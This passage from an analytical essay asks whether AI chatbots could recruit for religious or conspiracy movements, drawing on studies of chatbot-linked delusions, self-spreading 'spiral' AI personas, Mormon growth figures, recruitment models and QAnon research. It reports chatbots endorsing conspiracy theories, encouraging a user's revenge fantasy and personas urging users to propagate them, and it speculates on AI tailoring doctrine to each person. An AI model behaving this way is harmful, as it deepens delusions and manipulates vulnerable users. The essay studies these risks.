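These cases don't show how often chatbots cause delusions, because people sought out the researchers or doctors after something had gone wrong. There are better figures for how many users show warning signs. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) cites another estimate that 0.15 percent of users, or 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

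Psychosis and mania existed long before chatbots, so many of the 560,000 would have been ill anyway. If ChatGPT had caused or worsened the symptoms of one in ten (an invented share), that would still be 56,000 people, far more than the two or three thousand American members the Unification Church had. But they would not share a creed, and few of them would know each other.

Hospital records provide evidence that does not come from an AI company. *New research*, from Aarhus University, describes a search for mentions of chatbots in the records of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients. In 38 cases, about seven in every 10,000 patients, chatbot use seemed to have worsened the patient's condition, most often by strengthening delusions. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, thinks the true number is much higher, because the search could find only cases that staff had written down. The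 patients were already mentally ill, so the rate does not apply to users in general.

Sharma and colleagues counted conversations rather than people, and found that fewer than one in 1,000 conversations with Claude had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. The researchers could seldom tell whether a user came to believe anything false, but some users adopted and acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. Users also rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm higher than average, so a company that trained its chatbot only to please people could make the problem worse.

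All these rates are low, but they describe products that companies did not design to convert anyone, so a chatbot built for that purpose might do better. Most persuasion experiments measure small shifts of opinion, whereas Torres changed his whole picture of the world and acted on it.

### The spiral communities

Some users with unusual beliefs about AI have found each other online. In September 2025, Adele Lopez published *The Rise of Parasitic AI* on the forum LessWrong, after going through "hundreds if not thousands" of possible accounts, mainly on Reddit. Lopez found that many people's chatbots had taken on similar personas that claimed to be sentient and kept returning to spirals, recursion and awakening. CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, a later report on the same investigation, calls these ideas a quasi-religious ideology and describes people who posted online on behalf of their chatbots.

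*Persona Parasitology* describes how the personas spread from user to user through "seeds" and "spores". These worked much like the message that one user described by Moore and colleagues pasted into conversation after conversation to bring back the same character. Lopez considered the personas parasitic because they encouraged people to help create more of them, but thought that psychosis was the exception and that many cases were fairly benign.

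These communities reversed the usual order of conversion. Lofland and Stark's recruits became attached to members and then came to share their beliefs. Many spiral believers seem to have bonded with a chatbot first, adopted its ideas, and only then looked for other people who shared them. The similar personas also gave strangers something in common. A single model can draw many users towards the same themes even when nobody intends it to, which partly answers the objection that a machine that adapts to each person would leave its admirers without a shared faith.

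Nobody knows how many people belong. Lopez's "hundreds if not thousands" refers to accounts examined, not followers, and one person may have several accounts. There is also no reliable count of Robotheists, who regard AI as divine. Large numbers of accounts can also mislead. *Prophet bots* (Hyde, 2026) describes Crustafarianism, a religion that AI agents appeared to invent on Moltbook, a social network where only AI agents may post. Moltbook had 1.5 million registered accounts within four days, but that figure is not a count of human believers.

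It is also unclear whether the spiral communities have lasted. *Persona Parasitology* already described the excitement about them as from "a few months back", but Jacobs (2026) was still reporting on them in *Spiralism*, published in a Swedish business newspaper in August 2026. Journalists may keep writing about a movement after most of its members have left. Many of the personas may have depended on GPT-4o, the model used in most of the chats that Moore and colleagues could identify.

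### Believing alone

A chatbot can evidently help produce a believer who belongs to no group. Psychiatrists may call such a person's belief a delusion. The World Health Organization's definition of the term, which Au Yeung and colleagues quote, excludes beliefs that are normal in the person's culture. The claim that an unseen being has chosen someone for a mission may therefore be a symptom if only that person believes it, but an article of faith if thousands do. Other believers provide company and also make the belief seem normal. A chatbot's agreement may be a poor substitute once everyone else in the user's life has rejected the belief.

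Users' behavior suggests that many want human company as well. People with AI partners gather in the Reddit community r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, where *CoMPASS* notes that they share their grief when a company changes the model. The GPT-4o protesters and the spiral believers also sought out others like themselves. All these groups would have had less reason to gather if a chatbot's approval were enough.

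A lone believer is also of little use to a movement. Miss Lee's converts pooled their wages and spent their evenings recruiting. Torres gave up his family and gained no fellow members, and someone who has stopped seeing friends cannot invite them to a meeting. Suppose that a chatbot converts 1,000 people, each of them brings in half a person on average, and those recruits do the same. The total eventually reaches

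1,000 + 500 + 250 + … = 2,000.

If the first 1,000 converts have no friends left to persuade, the movement can grow only as fast as the chatbot converts more users.

Someone who controlled a chatbot could try to do without a community by sending each believer separate instructions, so that people who had never met might carry out different parts of one plan. The documented delusions look nothing like this, since they seem to have grown mostly out of each user's own ideas and the chatbot's agreement. But some dangerous acts need no plan or group. One user whose logs Moore and colleagues read believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend, and he wrote that he would kill its staff or die trying. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back, and then take revenge with her beside him if he still wanted to.

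## Are movements small because recruiters are few or because willing people are few?

A movement could use as many machine recruiters as it can afford, but they could recruit only willing people, meaning those who would join under some realistic approach. If movements stay small because few members have time to recruit or friends they could recruit, machines could make them much larger. But if movements stay small because few people are willing to join, extra recruiters will mostly meet people who refuse.

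### How slowly successful movements grow

The Mormon church is one of the most successful religions of the past two centuries, yet it never grew explosively for long. Stark gives its membership as 51,839 in 1850 and 9,439,000 in 1995, or about 3.7 percent growth a year. At that rate, every 27 members gained one net new member a year, through conversion or birth. Most new members late in this period were converts. In 1993 the church baptized 304,808 converts and 76,312 children of members.

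In a chapter of *The Future of Religion* (1985) on "the arithmetic of social movements", Stark and Bainbridge worked out what a constant growth rate implies. Stark later did the same for early Christianity. According to Psephizo's *How fast should the church grow?*, he estimated that it grew by 40 percent a decade, close to the Mormon rate. A group of 20 people growing at that rate would have 28 members after ten years, about 108 after fifty, and a million after roughly 320. Its founders would not live to see it become large, and Stark noted that movements often get discouraged and give up.

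A small movement may therefore just be young, but that does not explain why the Unification Church stayed small. It had 21 American converts in mid-1963, and at the Mormons' growth rate it would have had 57 members by 1991. It had two or three thousand by then, so it had grown much faster than the Mormons and then stalled. Iannaccone, quoted in *Notes on Brainwashing & ‘Cults’*, says its full-time American membership never exceeded a few thousand.

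Hare Krishna was about the same size in 1991, so each movement had recruited roughly one American in 100,000. One drew mainly on strangers and the other mainly on friends, but both expected a great deal of their full-time members, and perhaps few Americans were willing to live that way. Both also lost members quickly, which would have kept them small even if many people had been willing to join.

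### Running out of recruiters

The mathematician John Hayward models the growth of churches as an epidemic, with believers as the infected people. *Growth and Decline of Religious and Subcultural Groups* (Hayward, 2000) starts with a church whose members all keep recruiting for life. Growth is slow at first, speeds up as converts bring in more converts, and slows when most of the people a believer meets already belong. If 1 percent of the population believes at the start and each believer can convert 0.4 people a year, 99 percent will believe after a little over 20 years.

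No revival has ever converted a whole population, so Hayward changed the assumption about recruiters. In the revised model, only "enthusiasts" recruit, and they eventually stop because they run out of friends to invite, become busy with other church work, or lose their zeal. The church takes off only if each enthusiast produces more than one new enthusiast before stopping. Growth ends when too few enthusiasts are left, even if many unbelievers remain.

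Hayward fitted this model to the Welsh revival of 1904–5, when church membership rose from 48.9 to 53.4 percent of the population. If every convert became an enthusiast, each could have converted about two people in a country of unbelievers. About half of Wales already belonged to a church, so each converted only about one, barely enough to keep the revival going. But the membership figures also fit a revival in which only one convert in ten became an enthusiast and each enthusiast could convert 18 people.

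An AI recruiter would not lose its zeal or run out of acquaintances. Hayward's *Mathematical Modeling of Church Growth* (2018) notes that one person can visit only so many people in a day and keep up only so many friendships, and suggests modelling recruitment through mass media separately. AI might also revive the zeal of existing members. *A deterministic model for church growth with internal revival*, which extends Hayward's work, allows members who have stopped recruiting to start again, and finds that a church can then have more than one possible equilibrium below the usual threshold for growth.

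Hayward's basic model treats every unbeliever as a possible convert, so it cannot show whether unwillingness is the obstacle. A movement that ran out of willing people would also grow quickly and then level off. The Mormon mission to Britain, for example, fits either explanation. In Stark's figures, members in Britain plus those who had emigrated rose from 3,917 in 1840 to 40,184 in 1850, but only to 43,932 in 1860. The mission may have used up most of the people willing to join. It may also have run short of recruiters, because more than 20,000 British Mormons left for America in the 1850s.

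### Do more missionaries mean more converts?

A better test is to see what happens when the number of recruiters changes. In 2012 the Mormon church lowered the minimum age for missionaries from 19 to 18 for men and from 21 to 19 for women, and thousands more signed up. The figures below for 2009 to 2015 come from Times and Seasons' *Converts per Missionary* (2016), and those for 2024 and 2025 come from the annual reports of The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints (2025, 2026).

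| Year | Missionaries | Converts | Converts per missionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 51,736 | 280,106 | 5.4 |
| 2012 | 58,990 | 272,330 | 4.6 |
| 2014 | 85,147 | 296,803 | 3.5 |
| 2015 | 74,079 | 257,402 | 3.5 |
| 2024 | 74,127 | 308,682 | 4.2 |
| 2025 | 78,596 | 385,490 | 4.9 |

The Associated Press reported that the number of missionaries rose by 44 percent in two years, but the number of converts rose by 9 percent. That is less than one extra convert a year for each extra missionary, compared with an average of between four and five per missionary before the increase. If a shortage of missionaries had been the only limit, the number of converts would have risen by 44 percent too.

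Independent researcher Matt Martinich told The Salt Lake Tribune that the main problem was where the church had sent the new missionaries. Many went to the United States and Latin America, where, according to Religion Watch, he thought the "market" might be saturated. A church spokesman quoted by the Deseret News suggested that the world had become more secular. Another church representative had earlier told PBS that each missionary was making fewer converts partly because missionaries were spending more time helping converts to stay. The church had also gained missionaries without gaining many ordinary members, whose friends are the most promising recruits. The new missionaries may therefore have been short of introductions rather than of people willing to listen.

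In 2015, however, the number of missionaries and the number of converts both fell by 13 percent. If the extra missionaries had been useless, losing some of them should have made little difference to the number of converts.

Over a longer period, the case for a shortage of willing people is stronger. The church had 48,567 missionaries in 1994 and 53 percent more in 2024, but it made only about 1 percent more converts in 2024 than in 1993. Stark's highest projection was 260 million members by 2080, and the church was ahead of that projection until 1995. If it had kept growing at its average rate since 1850, it would have had nearly 28 million members by the end of 2025, but it reported 17.9 million.

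Converts then rose 25 percent in 2025, while missionaries rose only 6 percent. Religion News Service's *How the LDS Church is growing — and shrinking* (2026) attributes part of the upturn to heavy spending on social media advertisements, many of which don't name the church. One Instagram account, Followers of Christ — PNW, describes its creators as "people just like you" and offers comforting messages about faith and self-esteem. One recent convert clicked a link to ask for someone to come and pray with her, and Mormon missionaries arrived.

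An AI could work similarly, by finding people who are already interested and passing them on to human members. If the advertisements did cause the jump, missionaries had been missing people who were willing to listen. But Catholic churches in America were also gaining a surprising number of adult converts, so interest in religion may have been rising anyway. Even in 2025, a record year for the missionaries, their church gained only one convert for every 46 members, compared with one for every 23 in 1990.

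### Adding machines to the model

A simple model can separate a shortage of recruiters from a shortage of willing people. The one below is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented:

dN/dt = (hN + M) × q × (1 − N/K) − δN

N is the number of members, and dN/dt is its yearly rate of change. Each member contacts h people a year, and machines contact another M. When nobody has joined yet, a fraction q of these contacts lead to conversions. K is the size of the willing pool, so 1 − N/K is the share of the pool that has not yet joined. As that share shrinks, a contact becomes less likely to produce a convert. Members leave at a rate of δ a year and return to the pool.

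Without machines, M is zero. While the movement is small, N/K is close to zero too, and the equation becomes

dN/dt ≈ (hq − δ)N.

The movement therefore grows only if hq, the number of people each member converts in a year, is greater than δ. If each member contacts 20 people a year and 2 percent of them join, hq is 0.4. If δ is 0.5, the movement dies out even if a million people are willing to join. If δ is 0.3, it stops growing once it has recruited a quarter of the pool (1 − 0.3/0.4). A movement can therefore stay small even when most of the willing people have not joined.

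If machines do all the recruiting, h is zero and the movement has no such threshold to cross. It grows until conversions equal departures, which happens when

Mq(1 − N/K) = δN, or N = MqK / (Mq + δK).

The table gives the final number of members when δ is 0.5, which means the average convert stays for two years. Mq is the number of converts machines would make in a year if nobody in the pool had joined yet.

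| Willing pool (K) | Mq = 100,000 | Mq = 1 million | Mq = 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 67,000 | 95,000 | 99,500 |
| 1 million | 167,000 | 667,000 | 952,000 |
| 10 million | 196,000 | 1.67 million | 6.67 million |

With a pool of a million willing people, increasing machine recruiting a hundredfold increases membership less than sixfold. About one in 1,000 Mormon cold contacts leads to a conversion. At that rate, an Mq of 10 million would take 10 billion contacts a year, or ten for each of a billion users. Once machines have recruited most of the pool, the movement can grow much larger only if more people become willing to join.

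Machines could make more difference to a movement that would otherwise die out. The movement in which each member converts 0.4 people a year, with δ at 0.5 and a pool of a million, would settle at about 9,500 members if machines added up to 1,000 converts a year. Machines alone would sustain only about 2,000. The rest would join because the machines' converts recruit their own friends, which they could not do if a chatbot had cut them off from everyone they knew.

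The model's assumption that people who leave can rejoin as easily as anyone else can join is too generous. In one of Hayward's simulations, members left at a rate of 3 percent a year and never became open to conversion again. The church settled at 25 percent of the population. Raising the conversion rate made little difference to its final size, although it changed how many people ended up "hardened" against the faith. When 1 percent of these hardened people became open to conversion again each year, the church settled at 35 percent.

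If nobody ever rejoins, the number of people who become willing each year limits how many a movement can recruit per year in the long run. If 20,000 people a year become willing to join and converts stay for two years on average, the movement cannot sustain more than 40,000 members, however many machines it uses to recruit. It might briefly grow much larger by recruiting everyone who was already willing, then shrink as they left.

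### Who is willing to join?

The number of potential recruits depends partly on people's circumstances before they meet the movement. *The Not-So-New Religious Movements* (Barker, 2014) observes that new movements tend to appeal to an unusual section of the population. Many older ones attracted poor or oppressed people, while the best-known movements of the 1970s mostly attracted well-educated, white, middle-class people in their early twenties. Few of these young recruits had children or elderly relatives to look after, so they were free to travel and recruit. Someone with a family and a mortgage might have agreed with a movement's teaching but been unable to live by its rules.

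The people who join can change over time. Lewis's data in *Sects & Stats* on recruits to seven contemporary movements do not fit the idea that converts are mostly young people in crisis. In six of the seven, the age of new converts had gradually risen. Lewis worked backwards from current data, which could exaggerate the trend. People who joined at 60 several decades ago are mostly dead and may be missing from the figures. But if older people really are joining, the typical recruit of the 1970s is a poor guide to who might join now.

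Stark expects most converts to be religiously inactive people, since active members of other churches have less reason to switch. In 25 Canadian metropolitan areas, Mormons made up a larger share of the population where more people reported no religion, with a correlation of 0.60 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match). The correlation was 0.65 across American states, excluding Utah and Idaho because so many Mormons there were born into the church or moved there. Migration could still explain part of the pattern, since Mormons have also moved to other western states, where fewer people belong to churches.

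More recent American figures fit Stark's theory less well, because many people without a religion seem not to want one. The share of Americans with no religion reached 36.2 percent in 2022. If they had been willing to become Mormons, the church should have prospered. Instead, according to surveys described by Religion News Service, the share of adults who call themselves Mormon has nearly halved over about 20 years, to 0.9 percent in 2025. The 2025 figure rests on only 161 Mormon respondents, but the decline has been long and steady.

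Hardship does not always create willing recruits either. The British mission flourished among the poor in the 1840s, but Mormon membership grew by only 11 percent in the first half of the 1930s, during the Great Depression, compared with 17 percent in the first half of the 1920s. The church could not offer unemployed Americans anything as attractive as passage to America had been for poor Britons. The Depression may also have reduced the number of recruiters, if families could no longer afford to support missionaries.

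### Keeping what recruits already believe

A movement might enlarge its pool of willing people by changing what it asks them to believe. Stark compares religious knowledge to capital, because learning scriptures, prayers and customs takes time and effort. People prefer a new religion that lets them keep using what they have learned, so a new movement should do best when its teaching continues the religion they already have.

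Stark tests this idea by comparing the Mormons with the Jehovah's Witnesses, whose teaching is closer to conventional Christianity. The Witnesses should do better in Christian countries, and in Europe they outnumbered the Mormons by 3.4 to 1. In Asia, where neither group has much in common with local religions, the two were similar in size. But in Latin America, which is usually considered Catholic, the Mormons outnumbered the Witnesses by 2.3 to 1.

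Stark argues that many Latin Americans know little orthodox Christianity and still hold older beliefs, which the Book of Mormon fits well because much of it takes place in the ancient Americas. Some Guatemalan Mormons identified Jesus with the Sovereign Plumed Serpent of the *Popol Vuh*, a Mayan epic, and called Mayan ruins by names from the Book of Mormon. This explanation is plausible, but Stark offers it after the result did not fit the simpler prediction. He also acknowledges that the Mormons put extra missionary effort into Latin America.

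The Pacific islands are a more striking example of how much the size of the pool can vary. Mormons read one passage in their scripture as an account of how people first settled Polynesia, and many Polynesians accept this account. Stark reports that Mormons made up 37 percent of Tonga's population and 25 percent of Samoa's, far above their share in the United States. Some of these members were born into the church, and small island societies differ from America in many other ways. Still, a doctrine that few people will accept in one country can win over much of the population in another.

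A machine could adapt a doctrine to each person instead of each country. It might present the same movement to a Christian as the fulfilment of the Bible, to an environmentalist as a way to save the planet, and to a lonely person as a family. Many people might then accept a message they would have rejected in its original form. In the table above, raising the pool from 1 million to 10 million increases final membership from 952,000 to 6.67 million when Mq is 10 million. The AI experiments on policy opinions do not test whether people would accept a whole worldview adapted to them.

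But converts who each accepted a different message might be unable to act together. In the New Age groups that Stark describes, every member's ideas count as equally valid, so nobody has the authority to direct the others, and the group remains a discussion circle. The Guatemalan Mormons avoided this problem because they interpreted the same book in a local way but belonged to the same church as Mormons elsewhere. A machine might succeed similarly by adapting how it introduces the doctrine while keeping a shared scripture and leadership for all members.

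Relaxing a movement's rules could also bring in people who contribute little. Stark thinks strict rules strengthen a church by keeping out "free riders", who enjoy the benefits of membership without sharing the work. In American surveys from 1972 to 1994, 91 percent of Mormons who attended church every week said they identified strongly with their religion, compared with 25 percent of those who attended less often. Looser rules might bring more of the less committed to services, where their lack of interest could discourage the rest. An AI that adapted its message to everyone might therefore win many people who profess a movement's beliefs but few who also work for it.

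### Rivals for the same people

Movements must also compete for recruits. The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society cites a 1995 count of more than 1,500 religious groups in the United States, about half of them unconventional, and notes that the vast majority of new movements are small. If a million Americans were willing to join an unconventional group and were split equally among 750 such groups, each would have only about 1,300 members. The small size of each movement is therefore weak evidence that few people are willing to join one.

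Abrams, Yaple and Wiener (2011), in *Dynamics of social group competition*, model a similar contest between religion and having no religion. In the simplest version of their model, the share of people with no religion, x, changes at the rate

dx/dt = c × x × (1 − x) × (2u − 1).

Here u is how attractive it seems to have no religion, on a scale from 0 to 1, and religion's attractiveness is 1 − u. If u is greater than 0.5, the last bracket is positive and religion eventually disappears, however many believers there were at the start. If u is less than 0.5, the non-religious group eventually disappears. The constant c determines only how quickly either change happens.

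By analogy, a machine that made people quicker to switch sides would speed up the outcome without changing which side wins. To change the winner, it would have to make its movement seem more attractive than the alternatives. Attractiveness may also change over time, although the model assumes it is constant. Abrams and colleagues predicted that nearly 70 percent of the Dutch would have no religion by mid-century, but in the United States the share with no religion fell from 36.2 percent in 2022 to 31.8 percent in 2025.

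Rival movements could use machines too. In the illustrative model, a single movement with a pool of a million, a δ of 0.5 and an Mq of 10 million ends up with 952,000 members. If a second movement has the same machines and recruits from the same pool, each ends up with about 488,000. Ten such movements would have about 99,500 members each, although together they would have recruited nearly everyone willing to join.

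## Did recruiting online loosen the limits?

The internet made it very easy to contact strangers long before AI chatbots existed. Online conspiracy communities should therefore have grown far larger than older movements if the main limit on growth was a shortage of recruiters, or grown quickly and then stopped if it was a shortage of people willing to join.

Much of the evidence concerns QAnon, which began in 2017 on the message board 4chan. Its followers believe that a government insider sent them secret messages about Donald Trump's battle against child traffickers in the "deep state".

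### Who joins a conspiracy forum?

Reddit is a network of more than a million forums, including r/conspiracy, where users discuss conspiracy theories of every kind. In *Pathways to conspiracy*, Klein, Clutton and Dunn (2019) paired each of 15,370 people who eventually posted there with someone who never did. The two people in each pair had made their first Reddit posts in the same forum within a day of each other. The study compared only comments written before the r/conspiracy user first posted there.

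The future posters had already written a median of 743 comments, compared with 300 for the controls, and used more words about crime, stealing and law. The gap for crime words was 0.45 standard deviations. If scores in both groups followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen future poster would score higher on crime words than a randomly chosen control about 62 percent of the time. Future posters also wrote less about friends and affection, which may be a sign of isolation, but hardly differed in how much they wrote about fear or sadness.

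Future conspiracy posters also spent their time in different forums. They outnumbered the controls by 2.4 to 1 in political forums, but their language there was much like everyone else's. Their language did stand out in the general forums that nearly everybody uses. Klein and colleagues concluded that people with a suspicious outlook had sought out places where it was normal. The forums may have strengthened that outlook, but probably did not create it. In Lofland and Stark's terms, most of these people were already seekers.

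The sample excludes anyone who had not been posting regularly on Reddit for six months beforehand, so it misses people who came to the site for the conspiracy theories. There may have been many of them. *Characterizing Reddit Participation of Users Who Engage in the QAnon Conspiracy Theories* (2022) found that most of the early QAnon users it identified became active on Reddit only after QAnon appeared, though some may have been existing Reddit users with new accounts.

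Contact with members also predicted joining. In *What Makes People Join Conspiracy Communities?*, Phadke, Samory and Mitra (2020) compared about 30,000 future members of 56 conspiracy forums on Reddit with a similar number of people who never joined, matched on when they had started using the site, how much they posted and what kinds of forums they used. The strongest predictor was the share of a person's replies, sent or received, that involved current members. People one standard deviation above the average on this measure had almost five times the odds of being future members, with other factors held constant.

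This is weaker evidence for the network limit than it first appears. People mostly joined after talking to members, but these were replies between strangers who often knew only each other's usernames, and a bot could write millions of such replies. The replies also may not have caused anyone to join, since someone who already suspects a cover-up will join discussions about cover-ups and meet members there. Future joiners received somewhat more replies from members than they sent, but this was a weak predictor, so there is little sign of members seeking out recruits. Phadke and colleagues say that their data cannot establish causes.

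Future joiners also had more of their comments voted down by other users or removed by moderators. Phadke and colleagues suggest that people who felt unwelcome elsewhere found acceptance in the conspiracy forums. If so, ordinary users and moderators may have helped recruit them without meaning to.

Online records could also help a recruiter decide whom to approach. The full statistical model correctly classified 73 percent of people when half of them were future joiners, but joiners would be much rarer in real life. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 users are going to join. At the error rates that Phadke and colleagues report, the model would flag about 25,000 people, including 700 future joiners. The recruiter could skip three-quarters of the users and still reach 70 percent of the future joiners, but 97 percent of the people approached would not have joined on their own. A modern AI could probably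 predict better than this 2020 model, which relied largely on word counts and simple measures of activity.

Believers' families also emphasize what their relatives thought before they joined. *Beyond the Rabbit Hole* (2026) analyses posts from r/QAnonCasualties, a forum for people who feel they have lost someone to QAnon. A conservative outlook was the strongest precursor in these accounts, although believers' other vulnerabilities varied widely. The posters were recalling the past after a painful break, and families who saw no harm in a relative's beliefs had little reason to post.

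### Did YouTube recruit strangers?

A website can also introduce people to a movement without any member's involvement. Critics said YouTube's recommendation system led ordinary viewers to increasingly extreme videos. In 2019 the company changed the system to recommend fewer such videos.

Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, tested this accusation in the second half of 2020. They recruited 1,181 Americans who agreed to install software that recorded which videos they watched and which YouTube recommended. They used experts' lists of "alternative" channels, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalized, and "extremist" channels, such as those run by white supremacists. These categories only partly overlap with conspiracy theories.

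About 1.7 percent of participants accounted for 80 percent of the time spent on alternative YouTube channels, and 0.6 percent for 80 percent of the time spent on extremist ones. People who subscribed to at least one alternative channel accounted for 93 percent of the views of alternative channels. About half of all views of alternative and extremist videos came through links outside YouTube, such as those in social media posts.

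Chen and colleagues counted a rabbit-hole event only if someone followed a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel and did not already subscribe to any channel of that type. This happened to 3 percent of participants, and 1 percent reached an extremist channel this way. Longer viewing sessions did not lead to more extreme videos. People who watched alternative channels without subscribing to any spent an average of 12 seconds a week on them.

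People's earlier views mattered much more. A 2018 survey had measured most participants' hostility towards women. The researchers' model predicts that a person with the lowest possible score would watch alternative channels for less than half a minute a week, and a person with the highest for more than six hours. But YouTube may have helped create that hostility before 2018, when its recommendations could have been more extreme. The study also missed viewing on phones, so Chen and colleagues treat their count of rabbit-hole events as a minimum.

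Even a rare event can affect many people on a site this large. Three percent of American adults is about 7.7 million people. If they became committed followers at the Mormon success rate for door-to-door contacts, one in 1,000, there would be 7,700 new followers, more than twice the Unification Church's American membership in 1991. The recommendation system was not designed to convert anyone. When reaching people takes little effort, a sizeable movement can therefore form without any one contact becoming more persuasive.

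### Did conspiracy beliefs become more common?

If recruiting online had loosened the limits, more people should believe in conspiracy theories than before. Uscinski, Enders and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Have beliefs in conspiracy theories increased over time?* by repeating old survey questions word for word. Of 46 conspiracy theories and related false claims, seven had gained believers, 17 had lost them and 22 showed no significant change. Most Americans, however, think that belief in conspiracy theories has increased.

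Most of these questions were first asked after 2010, when the internet was already part of everyday life. Ten were first asked between 1966 and 1996, so they give a better before-and-after comparison. By 2021, agreement had risen significantly on two of the ten, fallen on six and barely changed on the other two. Belief that more than one man was involved in President Kennedy's assassination rose from 50 to 56 percent, and belief that the moon landings were faked rose from 6 to 10 percent. Belief that the police had framed O.J. Simpson fell from 34 to 11 percent.

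Newer theories did not start out with more believers than older ones had. This comparison matters because old theories may fade simply because people stop talking about the events, while new theories take their place. General conspiracy thinking, measured for example by asking people whether secret plots control much of our lives, also showed no upward trend between 2012 and 2021. In six European countries, Uscinski and colleagues made 35 comparisons between 2016 and 2018 and found one significant increase and seven decreases.

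QAnon seems to have grown very quickly and then stopped. In August 2019, less than two years after it began, 5 percent of Americans said they were believers in QAnon. In May 2021, after a pandemic and a bitterly disputed election, 6 percent did, and the difference could be due to chance.

QAnon grew so fast partly because it required few people to change their minds. Many of its claims about the deep state, Satanic cults and sexual abuse had circulated long before 2017. In May 2021, 34 percent of Americans agreed that elites in government and Hollywood were running a massive child sex trafficking racket. QAnon gave people who already thought this way a name, a story and places to meet.

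### How many Americans believe in QAnon?

Other surveys have found many more believers. The Public Religion Research Institute (PRRI), an American polling organization, asks people whether they agree that Satan-worshipping pedophiles control the government, the media and the financial world, that a storm will soon sweep away the elites and restore the rightful leaders, and that true American patriots may have to resort to violence to save the country. PRRI's *QAnon Beliefs and Believers* counts people who completely or mostly agree with these three statements as "QAnon believers".

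By this measure, believers rose from 14 percent of Americans in March 2021 to 18 percent a year later, according to PRRI's *QAnon Beliefs Have Increased Since 2021*. Over the same year, the share who completely rejected the statements fell from 40 to 30 percent. The Freedom From Religion Foundation, a secularist group, reports that PRRI's figure for believers was 23 percent two years after the first survey.

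In the spring of 2021, one survey counted 6 percent of respondents as QAnon believers and another counted 14 percent, probably mainly because the questions were worded differently. Uscinski and colleagues asked people whether they were believers in QAnon, while PRRI asked whether they agreed with statements that don't mention it. Someone who has never heard of QAnon could agree with PRRI's statement that a storm is coming, and some people who accept all of QAnon's claims may dislike the label.

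People also agree with statements they have hardly thought about. Uscinski and colleagues asked about a theory, made up by other researchers, that the government promotes compact fluorescent light bulbs because they make people obedient. As far as anyone knows, the theory never spread among the public, yet 11 percent of Americans agreed with it in 2011 and 12 percent in 2021. The invented cult in the Washington survey after Jonestown got a similar response.

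Wording can explain why PRRI's figures are higher, but not why they rose, since PRRI kept asking about the same statements. The two sets of surveys don't contradict each other about the trend, because Uscinski and colleagues stopped in May 2021, just after PRRI started. But PRRI's measure can rise for reasons unrelated to QAnon. One of its three statements expresses support for political violence, which FFRF reports rose from 15 to 23 percent. Some of the new "QAnon believers" may just have been angrier about the direction of the country.

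### How often people change their minds

Surveying the same people repeatedly can show whether a steady overall level of belief hides many individual changes. In *People do change their beliefs about conspiracy theories* (2024), Williams, Ling and colleagues asked 498 Australians and New Zealanders about the same ten theories every month from March to September 2021. About 91 percent of the variation in their overall scores came from lasting differences between people, and only 9 percent from changes within the same person. Scores showed no upward trend, even though both countries had lockdowns and were starting to vaccinate people against COVID-19.

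For each theory, a few people came to believe it and a similar number stopped. This implies that believers changed their minds at a much higher rate than sceptics, because there were far fewer believers. For example, if 12 people in 100 believe a theory, and three of them give it up while three others adopt it, a quarter of the believers have changed their minds but only about 3 percent of the sceptics have. Consistent with this, Williams and colleagues found that the scores of people with stronger conspiracy beliefs varied more from month to month. Beliefs were highly stable overall partly because many people never believed any of the theories.

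The sample was younger, more liberal and better educated than the general population, and it contained few people who strongly believed several theories. The ten theories had also been around for some time, and people may change their minds more often about new ones.

Changes in people's lives seem to affect their beliefs only slightly. Albath, Greifeneder and colleagues (2024), in *Does Lower Psychological Need Satisfaction Foster Conspiracy Belief?*, followed 55,269 New Zealanders from 2019 to 2022. People who felt less control over their lives or less belonging tended to believe more conspiracy theories throughout, but changes in a person's feelings were only weakly linked to later changes in that person's beliefs. *Owners of a conspiratorial heart?* reports that lonelier people believe more conspiracy theories on average, but finds no evidence that either leads to the other. An AI that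 waited until someone became lonely to try to persuade them might therefore gain less than Lofland and Stark's idea of a turning point suggests.

These surveys measure what happens in ordinary life, when few people encounter a determined persuader, so they do not show that beliefs are impossible to shift. In experiments, AI conversations have both lowered and raised conspiracy beliefs.

There is less evidence about committed members who leave. *The Cognitive Science of Extremist Ideologies Online* (2021) suggests that people may leave online extremist groups when the group's explanations stop satisfying them, perhaps after arguing with critics. If this is right, arguments may matter more in online groups than they did in Miss Lee's group, where friendship came first. But according to the paper, leaving is more complicated when a believer also has relationships with members offline.

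### What happened when platforms banned QAnon

In September 2018 Reddit banned its QAnon forums, including r/GreatAwakening, which had 24,569 users. Monti, Cinelli and colleagues (2023), in *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming*, estimated that 32 percent of the QAnon users left Reddit altogether and joined Voat, a similar site with almost no moderation. The estimate was 4 percent for users of r/fatpeoplehate, a forum for mocking fat people that Reddit had banned in 2015.

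The QAnon users who moved also partly rebuilt their old circle of contacts. They had met as strangers online, but many had evidently formed bonds afterwards, as Hare Krishna's recruits did, and valued them enough to follow them to another site. Users who completely left Reddit were about as active on Voat as they had been before, while those who used both sites became less active. The share of toxic messages rose from 21 to 30 percent.

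The number who moved is uncertain. Monti and colleagues estimated it from the rise in new Voat users over several months and from usernames that appeared on both sites. *Is it a Qoincidence?* (2020) counted only about 2,300 users of Voat's main QAnon forum who had opened their accounts around the time of the ban. Voat itself shut down on December 25, 2020, according to *No Calm in The Storm* (2021).

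QAnon followers were among the crowd that stormed the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Twitter removed 70,000 accounts two days later. *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* examined posts from communities sceptical of vaccines, including one made up of leading figures on the American right. That group's share of the posts fell sharply after the removals and later partly recovered.

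Some of those affected by bans carried on elsewhere. *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* (Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli, 2023) studied Gettr, a social network popular with the far right. People whom Twitter had banned were five times as active there as people who still had Twitter accounts, and more of them kept using it. Those who moved may have been the most committed to begin with. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* reports the result in its title for users of another such network. *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* notes that researchers still disagree about whether bans work overall.

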